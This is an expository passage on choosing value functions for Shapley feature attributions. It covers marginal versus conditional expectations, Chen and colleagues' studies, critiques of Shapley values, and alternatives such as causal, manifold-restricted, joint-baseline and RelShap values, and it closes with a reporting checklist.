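Marginal values describe how a model responds to its inputs, while conditional values describe what a feature reveals about the model's output. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between them depends on the purpose of the explanation. They recommend marginal values, which are "true to the model", for understanding a particular model, and conditional values, which are "true to the data", for using a model to study the world. They think most applications of explainable AI are of the first kind, and they support the distinction with four small studies of linear models.

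### Correlated features and a feature the model omits

The first study uses the earlier model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ with the explicand $(1,1,1)$. The marginal credits are 1, 2 and 3. If every pair of features has correlation 0.5, the conditional credits are about 1.58, 2 and 2.42, and all three approach 2 as the correlation approaches 1.

Correlation also makes conditional values harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues repeated a sampling estimate 20 times and measured how much the results varied. The results did not vary when the features were independent, because each feature then contributes the same amount whichever others are known. When features are correlated, a feature's contribution depends on which others are known, so the estimates converge more slowly as the correlation rises. Conditional values therefore take the most computation where they differ most from marginal ones.

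In the second study, Chen and colleagues used survey data on 25,535 Americans to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model does not use body mass index, so that feature's marginal Shapley value is zero. When they included it among the features to be explained, its conditional Shapley value was not zero, and the other features became relatively less important. They suggest this could help detect bias, since a model may rely on a sensitive attribute through correlated features even if the attribute is not an input. They add that analyzing correlations directly can also find such proxies.

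### The loan test

The third study concerns rejected loan applicants who want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their means, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default after each step. The log-odds fell much further when the ranking came from marginal Shapley values than from conditional ones.

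No other ranking could have done better on this test than the one given by the marginal values. On the log-odds scale the model is linear, so replacing $x_i$ with its mean $\mu_i$ lowers the output by $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly the feature's marginal credit. Replacing features in order of marginal credit, largest first, therefore gives the largest possible reduction at every step. Chen and colleagues explain the result in much the same way.

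An example shows how the conditional ranking fails. Suppose a model's log-odds equal $x_2$, so it ignores $x_1$. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For an applicant with values $(2, 1)$, the conditional credits are 0.8 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$. The ranking therefore puts $x_1$ first, but replacing $x_1$ with its mean leaves the log-odds unchanged, while replacing $x_2$ with its mean lowers them by 1.

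So the test shows that conditional credits are a poor guide to changing a program's inputs, but it is weaker evidence about what helps applicants. They cannot change their age, and paying off a debt may alter several features at once, whereas the test changes only one input at a time.

If a model is non-linear, a feature's credit may not show how changing the feature would affect the score, even when the model has only one feature. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider the score $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. The average score is 0. A person with $x = 1$ has the highest possible score, 2, so the feature gets a credit of 2. Any change to $x$ would lower this person's score, although a positive credit for an above-average value might suggest raising $x$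 further. Moving $x$ to its mean lowers the score by 1 rather than 2.

### Finding the genes behind a drug response

In the fourth study, the aim is to learn about the data. Chen and colleagues took gene expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random as the true causes of a simulated drug response. The response was the sum of those 40 genes' expression levels plus noise. They fitted a lasso model, explained its predictions for many samples, ranked the genes by the average size of their credits, and counted how many true causes appeared by each point in the list. The marginal and conditional rankings both beat a random one, and the conditional ranking found more of the true causes.

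This test is fairer than the loan test because the right answer comes from the simulation, not from the formula for either kind of value. The choice of model still favours the conditional version. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and set the others' coefficients to zero. If it drops a true cause, that gene gets no marginal credit but still gets some conditional credit. However, conditional values also give credit to correlated genes that have no effect on the response. If two genes are nearly identical and only one affects the response, both will rank highly. That helps a biologist choose which genes to test next, but it doesn't identify the cause.

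Chen and colleagues then replaced the lasso with the Elastic Net, a regression that also penalizes the squares of the coefficients and so tends to share weight among correlated genes. Marginal values from the Elastic Net found more true causes than those from the lasso, and did about as well as conditional values from the lasso. The conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. For this purpose, changing the model was more practical than changing the expectation. A scientist who chooses the model can do this, but someone who has to explain a model that a bank already uses cannot. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the comparison would hold for non-linear models.

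More generally, they suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two expectations agree. Liu and Ungar (2021), in *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations*, try a rough version of this by combining related medical measurements before training. In a random forest that predicted survival, systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and the difference between them each ranked below a poverty index. When Liu and Ungar combined the three into one feature, blood pressure ranked above everything except age and gender. Doctors usually treat blood pressure as a whole, so the combined credit may be easier to act on. However, the explanation is of a new model, and the two expectations agree only if the groups of measurements are independent of one another.

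### The case against both expectations

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" and doubt that Shapley values are a good general measure of feature importance. Conditional values require a model of how the features depend on each other, and adding a copy of a feature changes them, as in the earlier examples. Two fairness audits of effectively the same function can therefore produce different numbers if only one counts a perfect copy of a sensitive attribute as a separate feature.

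Marginal values avoid this but depend on how the model behaves on off-manifold inputs. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited that dependence by building models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the hybrid inputs KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations look fair.

Chen and colleagues reply that having two value functions is not a flaw in the Shapley value, because each is meaningful in the right context. This is a good answer to the complaint that the two sets of credits disagree, but whichever one a user picks still has its faults. For example, an auditor has good reason to ask what the model itself does and will choose marginal values for that purpose, but a model built by Slack's method can make those values misleading.

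Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply even when the features are independent and the marginal and conditional expectations agree. If a model multiplies independent features that all have mean zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. For the values 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets a credit of 1/3. But adding 1 to the third feature raises the output by 10, while adding 1 to the first raises it by only 0.1. Equal credit makes some sense because halving any of the three values halves the output, but it doesn't show which feature would change the output most if increased by 1.

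They also argue that people prefer explanations that name a necessary cause. For example, a beetle's wings might grow long only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. If a long-winged beetle has both, people tend to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. This has the same structure as the glove game described earlier, with temperature as the right glove, so the Shapley value gives temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. Temperature gets the most credit, but the mutations still get some, whereas a person might name only the temperature.

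The evidence about users is more troubling. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Another study they cite found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Distinguishing between explaining the model and explaining the data does not solve either problem.

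Later criticism uses a logical definition of relevance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, and shows that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values while relevant ones have values of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are Boolean functions for which an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one.

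Take two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a model that returns 0 only for the input $(0,1)$. For the explicand $(1,1)$, $x_1 = 1$ is enough to guarantee an output of 1 but $x_2 = 1$ is not, so $x_2$ is irrelevant in this sense. Its Shapley value is still −1/8, because learning that $x_2 = 1$ lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2 when $x_1$ is unknown. Both results are correct, because the Shapley value averages over situations in which $x_1$ is unknown, while the logical definition concerns what was enough to settle this prediction. Someone who wants to know what was enough should not use Shapley values.

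### Why no value function keeps every advantage

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe the advice to choose by application as "pick one's poison" in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. They and others have looked for value functions that are true to both the model and the data. The example of the two bits that are always equal shows why any such function requires a compromise.

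The models $f(x) = x_1$ and $f(x) = x_2$ make identical predictions on every input that occurs, so a method that ignores the model's output on impossible inputs must give both models the same credits. If the method also gives nothing to a feature the model doesn't use, $x_2$ must get zero in the first model and $x_1$ must get zero in the second. Since the credits are the same for both models, both features must get zero in each. But the credits for the explicand $(1,1)$ have to add up to 1/2, so no method can satisfy all three requirements.

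**Causal Shapley values** apply the do-operator to the real features, so $v(S) = E\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right]$. Heskes and colleagues require a partial ordering of the features, which the user supplies by sorting them into groups, from causes to effects. The user also specifies whether the features in each group depend on each other through a hidden common cause or by affecting one another. The method can also split each feature's credit into a direct part, from its own value, and an indirect part, from its influence on the absent features.

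On real bike-rental data from Washington, D.C., the causal values distinguished a cool autumn day from a mild winter one, as they did in the earlier example with invented numbers. Computing them requires estimates of conditional distributions and causal assumptions that the data may not be able to confirm. The method can also still run the model on off-manifold inputs, because setting a feature breaks its link to its usual causes.

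*Asymmetric Shapley values*, a related proposal by Frye and colleagues, use conditional expectations but allow only orders in which causes come before effects. This gives up symmetry and can change the credits abruptly. For example, suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent bits is 1, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If both orders are allowed, each bit gets 1/4 when the output is 1. If the user declares that the first bit precedes the second, the credits become 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no effect on the second.

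**Manifold-restricted values** keep the intervention but discard unrealistic results. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, define

$$v(S) = E\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in \mathcal{Z}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is the region of realistic inputs. In the simplest version, the program splices the explicand's known values into the background rows as usual, uses a classifier to reject hybrids outside $\mathcal{Z}$, and averages the model's outputs over the rest. Changes to the model outside $\mathcal{Z}$ then have no effect on the credits. The cost is a second model, whose errors affect the explanation, and a decision about where realistic inputs end. Features the model doesn't read can get credit again. The number of surviving rows also depends on the coalition, so the game no longer splits into one game per background row, which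 is what makes interventional TreeSHAP fast.

**The joint baseline** of Yeh and colleagues weights the model's output by the probability density of the input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, b_{\bar S}),$$

where $b$ is a baseline. An improbable hybrid then counts for little, whatever the model returns for it. Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that satisfies their axioms, one of which limits how far $v$ can move when the model changes only in regions of low density.

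Yeh and colleagues tested this property on a network that predicts income from census data, with sex as one of its inputs. They retrained it to reverse its dependence on sex for unrealistic inputs while keeping its predictions the same for over 99% of test cases. The importance of sex fell sharply and turned negative under the marginal and single-baseline versions, but fell only slightly under the joint baseline. It also fell by more than half under two estimates of the conditional version. For one of these, however, they had altered the surrogate that estimates the worths, so that result shows a weakness of the estimator and not of the conditional expectation.

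The joint baseline gains this robustness by explaining $f \times p$ instead of $f$, which can distort the attributions. Taufiq and colleagues give an example with two independent standard normal features and the model $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets no credit even though it is the only feature the model uses. Conversely, features that a model ignores can get credit for how common their values are, as happens when the model always returns 1.

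**cc-Shapley**, by Martin and Haufe, replaces the usual contribution of feature $j$ to a coalition $S$ with

$$E\left[Y \mid X_j, do(X_S)\right] - E\left[Y \mid do(X_S)\right],$$

where $Y$ is the real outcome. It observes the feature in question but sets the others. In the earlier diabetes example, this removes the misleading negative credit for a large breakfast, since setting a patient's blood glucose would say nothing about whether they have diabetes. In another simulated example, the usual conditional values suggest that a high body mass index lowers the risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley reverses the sign.

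This method no longer explains a model, and its credits need not add up to a useful quantity. For example, if a patient has a glucose reading of 135 after eating 80 grams of carbohydrate, it gives about +0.07 to glucose and 0 to breakfast, although the patient's probability of diabetes is 0.08 below average. The method also requires a known causal graph and two fitted models for every feature and coalition, so Martin and Haufe do not present it as practical for large problems.

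**RelShap** uses rules from databases. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, average only over hybrids that satisfy a set of constraints $\Sigma$:

$$v(S) = E\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \text{ satisfies } \Sigma\right].$$

In the RelShap example, a rejected 35-year-old applicant's record includes a "life stage" feature that age determines. KernelSHAP combines an age of 35 with the life stage "older" and ranks life stage as the main reason for the rejection. RelShap excludes that combination, assigns life stage zero attribution in this case, and ranks age first.

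Lee and colleagues ran a controlled test with a model that depends only on age for valid inputs but adds an arbitrary amount for invalid ones. KernelSHAP violated the rule for valid inputs in 31.8% of coalitions, an estimated conditional method in 4.8%, manifold-restricted values in 5.1% and RelShap in none. Only RelShap always ranked age first. As in the loan test, this result was almost inevitable, because the model adds the arbitrary amount only for inputs that RelShap excludes. A perfect conditional distribution would exclude them too, but the test shows the advantage of a known rule over an estimated distribution. However, RelShap doesn't exclude combinations that are merely improbable, and it assumes its constraints are true, so a false rule found in a small dataset would distort the explanation.

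The table applies these value functions to the two equal bits, with $f(x) = x_1$ and the explicand $(1,1)$. It leaves out cc-Shapley, which explains an outcome instead of a model.

| Value function | What it needs | Credit to the unread bit | Depends on outputs for impossible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Background rows | 0 | yes |
| Conditional | Conditional distributions | 1/4 | no |
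| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | Causal ordering | 0 | yes |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | Causal ordering | 1/4 | yes |
| Manifold-restricted | Classifier for realistic inputs | 1/4 | no |
| Joint baseline (0,0) | Density of the data | 1/4 | no |
| RelShap | Rule that the bits are equal | 1/4 | no |

### What to report

Because so many value functions are in use, "the SHAP value of income" does not identify a single number. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes this point and proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that report such attributions. The checklist is the survey's own proposal, not an agreed standard. The table lists the items with the survey's example, a tree model of credit risk.

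| What to state | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Boosted trees; probability of default for one applicant |
| Features and any grouping | 14 columns |
| Baseline or reference data | 1,000 rows from the training distribution |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Treatment of coalitions | Exact, with interventional TreeSHAP |
| Axioms satisfied | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and others |
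| Approximation and randomness | Exact, with no sampling error |
| Sanity check | Credits change when the model's parameters are randomized |
| Faithfulness or stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| Known problems in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio have correlation 0.71 |

The entry on approximation is too favorable because it ignores the background error from using a sample of 1,000 rows. The infidelity score measures how well the credits predict the model's response to noise in its inputs, so, like the loan test, it can't show that marginal values are better than conditional ones.

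For SHAP, a reader also needs to know the package version, the explainer and the number of background rows the program actually used. With TreeExplainer, the reader needs to know whether it ran in interventional or path-dependent mode, and with KernelExplainer, whether feature selection was on. For conditional values, the reader needs to know which method modelled the dependence between features.

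None of the ten items covers the purpose of the explanation, which a reader needs to know to judge whether the value function is suitable. A sentence or two is enough to state it. For example, a lender could write that its feature credits are marginal Shapley values for the log-odds of default, averaged over 1,000 random training rows, and that they describe how the model responds to its inputs, not what would happen if the applicant earned more.
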